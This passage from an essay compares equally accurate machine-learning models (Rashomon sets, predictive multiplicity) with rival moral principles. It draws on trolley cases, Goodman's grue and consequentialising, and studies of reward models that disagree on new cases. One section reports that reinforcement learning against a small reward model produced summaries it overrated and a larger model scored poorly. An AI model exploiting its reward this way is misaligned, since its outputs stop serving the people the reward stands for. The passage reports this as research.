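*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The rearrest data had the highest discrepancy, while a data set on sleep apnoea had the highest ambiguity. Both measures changed considerably with the definition of "equally good", which could require models to be near the best in overall loss, in ranking people by risk, or in giving probabilities that matched actual frequencies.

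### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The rival model that produced the 17% discrepancy also weighted the features differently from the baseline. Being female lowered the total by 16.3 points in the baseline and 7.6 in the rival, while a misdemeanour charge lowered it by 0.2 points in the baseline and 7.5 in the rival.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures how much a model relies on a feature by swapping the feature's values between people at random, so that it carries no information about the outcome. The model's error on this scrambled data is then divided by its ordinary error. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest ratio in the Rashomon set to the highest.

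Fisher and colleagues used this to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by building models that imitate its violent-crime scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among the good imitations, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, criminal record and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So at least one good imitation doesn't rely on race and sex, while another's error would rise by 56% if they were scrambled. Every good imitation relies on the other three features. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex are probably not the main factors in the score, assuming that some good imitation relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

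Such a range tends to be wide when two features carry the same information. Fisher and colleagues give the example of age and wealth, which may both predict promotion, so that a model can do well by relying on either. Means and personal force also carry the same information in the switch and push cases, since both are absent in switch and present in push. "Forbid if means" and "forbid if force" therefore give identical results, though each relies entirely on a different feature.

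Fisher and colleagues also propose a version that scrambles a feature only among cases that match on all the other features. Scrambling "means" this way in the trolley data changes nothing, because cases with the same answer on force also have the same answer on means. Neither feature adds information about the two verdicts beyond what the other provides.

### Counting the whole set

Semenova and colleagues divide the size of the Rashomon set by the size of the class it comes from, and call the result the Rashomon ratio. For the trolley rules it is 4/16, or 25%. If a class contains every possible rule over yes/no features, and the rules must exactly fit the verdicts on n different cases, the ratio is always 2^−n. Twelve verdicts leave one rule in 4,096 whether there are five features or ten, so the set can be enormous even when the ratio is small. When Semenova and colleagues estimated the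 ratio for decision trees on 38 data sets, the large ratios were around 10^−37 percent.

They designed the ratio mainly to find out whether a simpler class is likely to contain an accurate model. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good model. They acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample of complicated ones. In their experiments, though, five standard methods of differing complexity all did about equally well on the data sets with the largest ratios. The methods sometimes also did equally well when the ratio was small.

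Researchers can now list the entire Rashomon set for one class of models, sparse decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. With ten yes/no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) describe a program that builds trees in stages, so it doesn't have to check every tree individually. At each stage, it calculates the best score an unfinished tree could reach if all its undecided branches predicted perfectly. If even that score is too poor, the program discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it.

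The score combines the tree's error with a penalty for each leaf. On a small benchmark called Monk2, the program found about 10^8 trees within 10% of the best score in about 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and other methods found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these older methods weren't good enough to belong to the set. For the COMPAS data, Xin and colleagues report 10^12 trees within 15% of the best score.

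The full list can also show what the good trees have in common. One data set recorded whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. Many different trees fit this data well, but in all of them the two most important features described how often the person already went to bars.

### What makes the set larger or smaller

By definition, raising the tolerance can only add models to the set. The earlier example with five features and twelve verdicts shows how quickly the set grows. In the table, every rule is allowed and the baseline agrees with all twelve verdicts.

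| Mismatches allowed | Rules in the set | Share of all rules | Ambiguity over 32 cases | Discrepancy over 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0.02% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 13,631,488 | 0.32% | 100% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 82,837,504 | 1.93% | 100% | 68.8% |

With no mismatches allowed, the rules can disagree on the twenty unjudged cases, and a single rule can contradict the baseline on all of them. Allowing one mismatch makes the number of rules 13 times as large. The rules can then disagree on all twelve judged cases too, because for each of these some rule in the set gets only that one wrong. A philosopher willing to overrule one verdict for a better principle can choose from this larger set.

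Semenova and colleagues proved an exact formula for ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. With p features, the volume of the Rashomon set is proportional to

ε^(p/2) × ∏ᵢ 1/√(σᵢ² + C).

Here ε is the tolerance in total squared error, C is the strength of the penalty, and each σᵢ measures how much the data vary in one direction. Doubling the tolerance doubles the volume with two features and multiplies it by 32 with ten.

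If two features always have the same value, a modeller can add five points to the weight of one and subtract five from the other without changing any prediction on the data. One of the σᵢ in the formula is then zero, and without a penalty the volume is infinite. The same problem arose with means and force, and it arises for any pair of features that always occur together.

More data of the same kind doesn't by itself reduce the disagreement. If a researcher adds a second batch identical to the first and uses no penalty, each σᵢ² doubles, but so does the total error that a fixed average tolerance allows, so the two effects cancel exactly. A larger sample can, however, justify a smaller tolerance. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in practice, and a larger sample reduces the uncertainty about which model that is.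 If moral rules have to fit the verdicts exactly, a thousand more verdicts on the switch case would eliminate none of them, while one verdict on the trap door case would eliminate half.

Removing a little data has a limited effect, at least for decision trees. Xin and colleagues proved that if a researcher removes a small group of examples, the best tree for the remaining data is already in the original Rashomon set, provided the tolerance is large enough. If the best score is 0.3 and the researcher removes 1% of the data, a tolerance of about 7% of that score is enough. This fits what Breiman found when he removed a few percent of his data.

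A more flexible class can increase or reduce the disagreement. If every rule is allowed, adding features greatly increases the number of rules that fit, as the earlier count showed. But a larger class may contain a much better model, and then the old ones no longer count as nearly optimal. In the artificial example from Marx and colleagues, the four best linear classifiers each get 25 of the 100 cases wrong. If the class contains every rule, "yes if exactly one feature is present" gets all 100 right and is the only rule that does. The linear classifiers disagreed because their class was too simple to contain that rule.

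Semenova and colleagues enlarged the model class by using deeper decision trees or more complicated equations. At first, the best model's error fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. After that, the error hardly changed and the ratio dropped. They found at least part of this pattern in all 52 of their data sets but did not prove that it must occur.

Noise is the randomness in the labels that the features can't explain, as when two defendants have identical records and only one is rearrested. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise leads to a larger Rashomon ratio through the analyst's decisions. When labels are noisy, complicated models fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on held-out examples. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are nearly as good as the best. *Amazing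 Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this as one theory of why the Rashomon effect is so common.

The theory does not imply that noisy labels enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. In ridge regression, they don't affect the set's volume, because the labels don't appear in the formula for it. The ridge regression proof in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* is about noise in the features, which acts like a stronger penalty on large weights and raises the Rashomon ratio by making the class less complex. The limit of 2R + ε on disagreement shows only that poor accuracy allows more disagreement, and the rearrest models reached about a quarter of that limit.

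### Why trained models agree so often

Trained models usually don't disagree about most open cases, even though these sets are large. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* concludes that disagreement depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, as well as on how many good models there are. The disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests.

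*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019) found strong agreement among image classifiers. It counted two models as similar on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. Two models that are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently should be similar on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of photographs. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reported that similarity among ImageNet classifiers was about 25 percentage points higher than independence predicts. It also found, across 66 ImageNet models, that a weaker model seldom got a photograph right when a much stronger one got it wrong. Mania and colleagues left open why the models were so similar. Some photographs may be harder than others for any model.

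Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answer. If a question has four options and two models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they agree a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that language models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

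*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers in much larger collections, one with 349 models and another with 71. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often. But two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

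Marx and colleagues' rearrest study helps to explain why this agreement occurs even though the Rashomon sets are large. They searched the whole set and also trained 1,100 models with a standard method, changing only the type and strength of the penalty on large weights. Ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7% among the competing models from the standard method, compared with 44% and 17% for the full search. The standard method had found only some of the good models, and these were relatively alike. Trained models can therefore agree because of the training method's inductive bias, even when the data do not determine the answer.

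Agreement between models is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose two models each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second model adds no evidence. The CoinRun agents were close to this second case, since they ran past the coin whatever their seed.

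Some of the correlated "errors" may be correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken. Accurate models will all give the same correct answer to such a question, which could partly explain why better models seem to err together more often. An expert can check the key to an exam question, but a moral case on which opinion is divided has no agreed key, so it is harder to tell whether principles that agree are all correct or have the same bias.

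## Why might moral principles behave like fitted models, and where does the comparison fail?

Philosophers have compared moral principles with fitted models. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes a moral model as taking the plain facts of a case and predicting what is right or wrong. The data are cases on which the philosopher already has a verdict. For example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most of us are confident that this is wrong, so we want any moral model to forbid it.

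Powers worries about overfitting, in which a model fits its data so closely that it reproduces their errors. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, yet he accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. People around him found unequal marriages unremarkable. A philosopher who counted that opinion as a verdict could make Kant's principle fit it by adding a clause about husbands' superiority. But Powers points out that under the new clause, unequal incomes and inequality in public life would also be acceptable. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

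Hanson's *Why health is not special* had earlier treated moral intuitions as data points and principles as curves drawn through them. Timothy Williamson's 2024 book on overfitting in philosophy takes its case studies from fields other than ethics. Greco's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2025) lists these fields as metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language.

Overfitting is a different problem from the Rashomon effect. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data from the same source, so a held-out test can detect overfitting. Models in a Rashomon set can all pass that test and still disagree on other cases. Powers does not discuss Rashomon sets or random seeds, so extending the comparison to them is an inference from machine learning. The predictions below are not established results in ethics.

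| In machine learning | In ethics |
|---|---|
| An input and its features | A case and the facts about it that might matter |
| A label | A verdict |
| A model | A principle |
| The class of models | The kinds of principle a philosopher will consider |
| Training data | Familiar cases that people have already judged |
| Inputs after a distribution shift | Novel cases |
| The random seed | Accidents, such as which cases someone thought about first |

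The last row is the loosest. An engineer can change the seed and run the training again, but nobody can rerun a philosopher's education.

### Five predictions

If the comparison holds, philosophers who agree on every judged case may still disagree on new ones. For rules in general, this follows from the earlier counts. The comparison predicts that it also happens with principles that sensible people would defend.

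Disagreements should also be concentrated in cases where features that used to occur together no longer do. This follows only if the serious candidate rules each rely on a few features. The counts alone don't imply it, because if every rule is allowed, the rules that fit the judged cases split evenly on every unjudged case. With five yes/no features there are 32 possible cases, and the features "means" and "personal force" have the same value in 16 of them. The rules "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" agree on those 16, including the ones nobody has judged, and disagree on the other 16.

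A third prediction is that something other than the verdicts selects the principle, and that this may be arbitrary. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical ones, such as small samples and noise; structural ones, such as unobserved variables; and procedural ones, such as an imperfect search or a deliberate restriction to simpler models. Ethics has counterparts to all three, since verdicts are few and sometimes mistaken, descriptions of cases leave things out, and nobody can think through every principle. But arbitrary selection need not produce visible disagreement. People who share an upbringing may all arrive at the same principle, much as every CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level.

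We should also expect rival principles to rest on different reasons, even where their verdicts agree. The survey *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025) lists multiplicity of explanations separately from multiplicity of predictions. Similarly, two philosophers can both forbid pushing the man off the footbridge, one because it uses him as a means and the other because it involves physical force.

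Finally, extra features should enlarge the set of rivals, and so should noisy verdicts, unless the philosopher responds to the noise by considering a smaller class of rules. If a sixth feature might matter in the example with five features and twelve verdicts, the number of fitting rules rises from about a million to 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15. A philosopher who suspects that one of the twelve verdicts is wrong, but doesn't know which, has to keep every rule with at most one mismatch, which makes the set 13 times as large. But Hanson argues that the more errors we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer. Someone who follows that advice and considers only rules that depend on at most one feature has at most twelve candidates.

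Experiments on language models and on people can test some of these predictions. Philosophers have also spent decades on the underlying problem.

### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and is examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that emeralds not examined by that date are green and the prediction that they are blue.

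A moral version is easy to construct. Say that an agent "misuses" a victim if someone first judges the case before 2030 and the death is a means to the rescue, or if someone first judges it later and the agent uses personal force. Until 2030, every verdict that fits "forbid if means" also fits "forbid if misuse". The two rules give different verdicts on trap-door cases first judged after that, because the death is a means but the agent uses no personal force.

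A natural objection is that the definition of "misuse" includes a date, unlike that of "means". Goodman answered the same objection about emeralds by arguing that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before a set date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

Goodman's solution was to rely on predicates that people have successfully used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This rules out "grue" and "misuse". But in ethics it would also favour "means", which moral philosophers have used for centuries, over "personal force", a recent label from psychology. The longer use of "means" is not evidence that muscular force matters less. If our moral principles depend on entrenchment, they depend partly on which distinctions earlier speakers happened to find useful,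 as the third prediction would suggest.

### Are the rivals serious?

Many philosophers of science think such examples prove little. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan objects that arguments from underdetermination treat whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable. This is a fair objection to measuring doubt by counting the million rules, but it doesn't affect the disagreement between "forbid if means" and "forbid if force", since a reasonable person could hold either.

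Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, argue against the idea that two theories could fit the evidence equally well forever. Two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later, because what scientists can observe changes as instruments improve, and because a theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions, which also change.

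Moral principles depend on further assumptions in the same way. "Forbid if means" gives no verdict on the footbridge case until someone settles the earlier dispute about whether the man's death is a means. If philosophers revise their account of intention, the principle's verdicts change, and it may no longer tie with another principle.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can support a claim without being one of its consequences. Magnetism in old rocks supports the theory that the continents have moved. That theory also implies that regional climates have changed, so the magnetism indirectly supports the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. In ethics, verdicts about organ transplants could support a general theory of what we owe to other people, and that theory could favour one trolley rule over another. Two rules that give the same verdicts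 in trolley cases may therefore have unequal support.

These arguments show how a tie between theories might be broken, but they don't guarantee that it will be. They also help less when the theories agree on every possible case.

### Theories that never disagree

The trolley rules agree on two cases and disagree on others, but some moral theories may agree on every case. In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann examines several attempts to construct such theories.

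Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it has the best outcome. Its critics object that it would permit killing one person to prevent several other killings. Some consequentialists reply by changing what counts as a good outcome. They can say that a killing I commit is far worse, relative to me, than killings by others. This version forbids me to kill the one, just as the critic's theory does. Philosophers call this method consequentialising, and its supporters claim it can match the verdicts of any plausible rival theory in every possible case.

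In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a chapter of the same book, Baumann compares this with deontologising, which turns a consequentialist theory into one based on duties. The consequentialiser copies every feature that the other theory treats as relevant, so both theories will give the same verdict on a new kind of case, such as how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. The deontologiser copies only the verdicts. In its simplest form, the result is a list of directives for particular cases, which gives no answer about new ones. More general duties can extend the list, but weights chosen to match the old verdicts may lead to different verdicts from the original theory's on new cases.

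Yang and Park found a similar difference in language models: copying a good model's internal map helped with new questions, but copying its outputs didn't. In both settings, two systems can give the same answers on familiar cases and still handle new ones differently.

Critics call consequentialising a gimmick. Baumann applies to ethics two complaints that Laudan and Leplin made about rival scientific theories generated by a recipe. The first is that such a theory is superfluous because it adds nothing we could observe. Baumann replies that a moral theory can offer a new explanation even if it gives no new verdicts. The second, which he thinks is harder to answer, is that such a theory is parasitic because its predictions have to be taken from the original theory. He replies that even if consequentialisers in fact start from the original theory's verdicts, a philosopher could have reached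 the same ranking of outcomes independently, by adjusting judgments about outcomes and judgments about acts to fit each other.

Baumann still wants examples that don't come from a recipe, and his best one is Derek Parfit's argument in *On What Matters*. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles. If he was right, these versions won't disagree about any new case. Many philosophers dispute parts of his argument.

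Dietrich and List (2017), in *What matters and how it matters*, give a formal account of how theories with the same verdicts can differ. They represent a moral theory by which properties matter in a given context and how they matter. These properties can depend on more than the option itself. Schwarz, explaining their approach, gives the example of taking a biscuit, which may be polite or impolite depending on the situation.

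The four trolley rules differ in both ways. "Forbid if means" and "forbid if force" differ in which property matters. "Forbid if both" and "forbid if either" use the same two properties but combine them differently. These differences eventually lead to different verdicts. Dietrich and List point out that two theories can also give exactly the same verdicts for different reasons. They call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content, where "deontic" means concerning what is permissible, forbidden or required.

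Baumann finds the same pattern, for a single kind of case, in the "dirty hands" debate over whether a president may torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers say that he should, but that he would still be acting wrongly. Consequentialists who think torture would have the best outcome say that he should, and that it is therefore right. Both sides recommend the same act but disagree about whether an act that someone should do can be wrong. Baumann doesn't treat this as a full example of underdetermination, because the two sides may give different verdicts on other cases.

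If two moral theories agree on every possible case, the tie between them is harmless to somebody who only needs to know what to do. The choice between "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" does matter to that person, because the two rules give different verdicts on the trap door case. A tie matters more to somebody who wants to know why an act is right. Baumann (2022) uses such ties to challenge moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*. In *A New Position in Metaethics*, he considers the possibility that we can know which acts are right without being entitled to believe any theory's explanation of why. That position depends on the best theories agreeing in their verdicts. If they disagree on new cases, as the trolley rules do, the doubt about explanations extends to the verdicts.

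Some philosophers would deny that two theories are rivals if no evidence could ever decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* cite John Norton's argument that one well-known pair is a single theory in two notations. A moral theory and its consequentialised counterpart give the same verdicts for different reasons, so whether they are also a single theory depends on whether a difference in reasons is enough to make them distinct.

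### What if there is no right answer?

The epidemic in the earlier example had a true infectious period that the early case counts didn't reveal. This is underdetermination, because a right answer exists but the evidence doesn't identify it. With indeterminacy, there is no right answer. Perhaps it is neither true nor false that dropping a man through a trap door to save five people is wrong. In that case, a philosopher who adopts "forbid if means" over "forbid if force" has neither discovered a truth nor made a mistake.

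This objection doesn't undermine any of the five predictions, because they concern how principles relate to verdicts and to each other. Powers assumes there are moral facts but doubts the project strictly needs that assumption. Without moral facts, though, we can't describe choosing the wrong principle as an error on new cases. Similarly, the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line was mistaken only relative to what its designers wanted.

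The fitting principles would disagree about the trap door in the same way whether the right verdict was unknown or didn't exist, so we can't infer from their disagreement which is true. It may also be that the surgeon's case has a right answer and some of the stranger trolley cases don't.

### Principles are supposed to explain

A program that recognises skin cancer is useful if its answers are right, but we expect more of a moral principle. In *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, Baumann says that moral theories serve both to yield the correct verdicts and to explain them. The silly rules counted earlier fit every verdict but explain none of them.

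This greatly reduces the number of candidates but doesn't settle the choice among the serious ones, because each comes with an explanation and philosophers disagree about which is better. Consequentialists appeal to the idea that it is always permissible to do what has the best outcome, and some claim this as an advantage of consequentialised theories too. Mark Schroeder objects that the idea is attractive only for goodness in the ordinary sense. He says he doesn't understand what "good relative to me" means, so he can't see why maximising it should be attractive. James Dreier answers with the example of a chess player who finds a good move. The move isn't good for the opponent and may not improve the player's life, but it is good relative to the player's position in the game.

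Emet, by contrast, argues that the consequentialised theory gives a poor explanation of the ban on killing, because it makes me give enormous weight to keeping my own hands clean. He prefers the Kantian explanation that a person's dignity forbids us from doing certain things to them, although both explanations lead to the same verdict.

So the prediction that rival principles rest on different reasons still holds, and it matters more in ethics than in medical diagnosis. The prediction that they will disagree on new cases also holds, but only for the smaller set of principles that explain something. The prediction that the choice among them is arbitrary is weaker. If good explanations tend to be true, a philosopher who chooses the best one has a reason for the choice that a random seed doesn't provide.

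### Judgment without principles

Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), denies that morality depends on principles. On his view, called particularism, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but I may have none if I learn that you stole it from the library. Dancy thinks a good moral judge looks at how the features of each case combine and doesn't need a general rule.

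If Dancy is right, asking which principle the verdicts support is a mistake. But the problem of new cases remains, because two particularists who agree about the switch and the push may still disagree about the trap door. The hundred BERT copies had no stated principle either, and some relied on shared words more than others.

Particularism also makes the verdicts less informative. If each feature has a fixed weight and an act is forbidden when the total is high enough, only 104 of the 256 possible rules over three yes/no features are available. A particularist can't exclude the other 152 in advance, because a feature's contribution may depend on context. Dancy's view therefore strengthens the prediction that extra features enlarge the set of rival rules. It weakens the prediction that disagreements concentrate in cases where features that usually occur together don't, since that prediction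 depends on each serious candidate using a few features in the same way in every case.

Dancy could reply that a good judge responds directly to the reasons in the new case rather than extrapolating from old verdicts. Such a judge isn't fitting anything, so the comparison with machine learning fails. But people learn moral judgment partly from examples, and someone who believes they see the reasons directly may be relying on a habit learned from those examples. If two experienced judges disagreed, their disagreement wouldn't show which of them, if either, has the ability Dancy describes.

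### Background theories

In machine learning, the labels usually stay fixed while the model changes, whereas moral philosophers often revise their verdicts about cases as well as their principles. *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* (Galan Tames, 2018) describes ethicists as working back and forth between intuitions about particular cases and general principles. John Rawls called the intended result reflective equilibrium, a state in which the verdicts and principles cohere.

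Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that this is too narrow. In wide reflective equilibrium, a person also considers background theories, such as theories about what persons are, what role morality has in society, and how people behave. Daniels added that these theories should draw at least partly on judgments other than the ones the principles have to fit. Otherwise they would add no new evidence.

This is the strongest of the five objections, because good background theories can rule out principles that fit the verdicts. Suppose these theories show that only two of the five features matter. Only 16 rules then remain, and if the twelve verdicts cover all four combinations of those two features, at most one rule fits exactly. Epidemiologists narrow their choice of models in the same way when they use studies of patients to estimate how long an infection lasts.

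But the background theories need support of their own, and several may fit what we know equally well. And if a principle clashes with a verdict, one philosopher may drop the principle, another the verdict, and a third the background theory that connected them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this difficulty holist underdetermination when it arises in science, and distinguishes it from a choice between rival theories. Lerner and Leslie (2013) discuss giving intuitions about general principles more weight than judgments about cases. Two people who start with the same intuitions but weight them differently may reach different equilibria.

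So all five predictions apply only to the choice among principles that remains after the background theories have ruled some out, and that choice might be small. The freedom to revise verdicts has the opposite effect. Like a higher tolerance, it lets more principles into the set. Which effect is larger depends on how much independent support the background theories have. General axioms, which act as added constraints, raise the same question.

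### Cases built to separate rivals

Engineers usually take training data from whatever source is available, but philosophers invent cases to distinguish between principles. For example, when two principles give the same verdicts on the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, someone constructs a trap-door version on which their verdicts differ.

This difference weakens the prediction that disagreements concentrate on cases where features that usually occur together are separated. Once philosophers have separated two features and agreed on the resulting cases, those features no longer cause disagreement. The prediction still holds for features that nobody has thought to vary. The trap door and loop cases looked alike when the table listed only means and force, but people rated them differently.

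The method also depends on getting reliable verdicts about strange cases. Powers counts 25 trolley cases in the index of one book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many of them with variations. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a trolley and a tractor both threaten five people. If the agent turns the trolley, it will hit one person, and hitting that person will stop the tractor. In a second version, the trolley still hits the person, but it also presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor. The two versions isolate whether hitting the person helps to save the five.

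Powers doubts that we should revise our models to fit cases like these, and recommends using cases that a simple rule can generate, such as a choice between harming one person and letting many come to harm. The standard switch and footbridge cases both qualify. This sensibly guards against overfitting, since verdicts on contrived cases may be unreliable. But four trolley rules fit both the switch and footbridge cases, and the cases that would distinguish these rules are more contrived. Leaving out the contrived cases therefore leaves more rival principles, but including them risks fitting the principle to mistaken verdicts.

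The other four predictions still hold despite this objection, though choosing cases carefully can shorten the list of rival principles. The prediction about noise becomes more important, because the cases that separate rival principles are often the ones people are least sure how to judge.

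## Do AI models trained on the same moral judgments diverge on new cases?

Researchers can train a language model many times on the same human judgments and compare the resulting models. Ideally, the labels would be moral verdicts. Most experiments so far have used other labels, such as people's preferences between two summaries, so they test the predictions about moral principles only indirectly.

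### Reward models

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so companies that build chatbots show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model on these choices, and it can score any response, including ones nobody has compared.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual method. If a reward model gives scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) to two responses to a prompt x, it predicts that people will prefer y₂ with probability

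1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 points to every response to one prompt doesn't change them. Infinitely many reward models therefore fit any set of choices equally well. Such shifts are harmless when comparing responses to the same prompt, because the ranking stays the same. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented them with a small penalty that keeps scores near zero, and then looked for disagreements about the ranking.

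Researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same judgments, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. In one task, people had chosen the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and in another, the more helpful of two replies from an assistant. These choices were general preferences, not moral verdicts. A third task used labels for whether one text follows from another.

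Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new responses written by a language model. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response.

| Task and model size (weights) | Accuracy on held-out choices | Same pick, shared pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% (standard deviation 0.3) | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65.1% | 39.4% |
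| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, although their accuracy was almost the same. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, but the fine-tuning seed alone produced a lot of disagreement. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree more, and those with a shared pretraining seed agreed less as they got larger.

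The scores suggest that two models pick different responses partly because several of the 16 are about equally good. With the largest models and the summaries, picking the best of 64 responses instead of a random one raised the picking model's own score by 2.2 points. It raised the scores from models with the same pretraining seed by 2.0 points, and from models with other pretraining seeds by 1.7. The other models thus mostly scored the chosen summaries above average too, but by different amounts, and they often ranked a different summary first.

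Companies also use the reward model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different reward models' rankings of the responses diverged as this training went on, particularly when the penalty was weak and the reward models had been pretrained with different seeds.

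They also scored the resulting summaries with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. When the smallest reward models guided the training, weakening the penalty at first raised the larger model's average score from −0.97 to −0.40. Weakening it further lowered the score to −1.78. The language model had learned to write summaries that got high scores from the small reward model but low scores from the large one.

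The mix of cases changed by accident in the railway example, but in reinforcement learning the optimisation changes it, by favouring cases that the reward model overrates. Something similar could happen with a moral principle. An agent who wants to save the five and accepts "forbid if force" has a reason to build trap doors, because that rule permits dropping the man but not pushing him. The agent's choices would then make one of the disputed cases common.

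### The same preferences, different starting models

Most developers start from a public pretrained language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and that choice also affects the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model preferred versions of "Freedom".

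Christian and colleagues looked for this pattern in ten leading reward models, using 54 variations of the prompt. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models apply consistent values.

The ten models also differed in how they ranked moral words. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These rankings are closer to ethics than a preference between summaries, but the evidence is weaker because only the result for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the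 models that ranked the words higher under the first prompt also did so under the second, so they may give those words high scores whatever the question.

These ten models had different training histories, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and preference data. The gap on achievement and relationship words was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and stabilised about a third of the way through. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of it. Models based on Qwen, another public language model, still differed from both after training on the same amount of data.

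Christian and colleagues contrast this with the effects of a random seed, because models from the same family have similar preferences across different sizes and minor versions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, in which reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on, even when the comparison accounted for their preference data. In ethics, the closest counterpart to the base model is probably a person's upbringing. Two people from different traditions could study the same cases and still keep some of their initial differences.

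### Writing the principles down

A reward model contains no stated principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to recover principles from people's choices. Their method looks for the list of at most n written principles, called a constitution, that best reproduces those choices when a language model uses it to judge responses.

First, a language model is given pairs of responses along with people's choices and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first response, the second, or neither. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The final list contains the principles with the most correct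 votes after subtracting incorrect ones.

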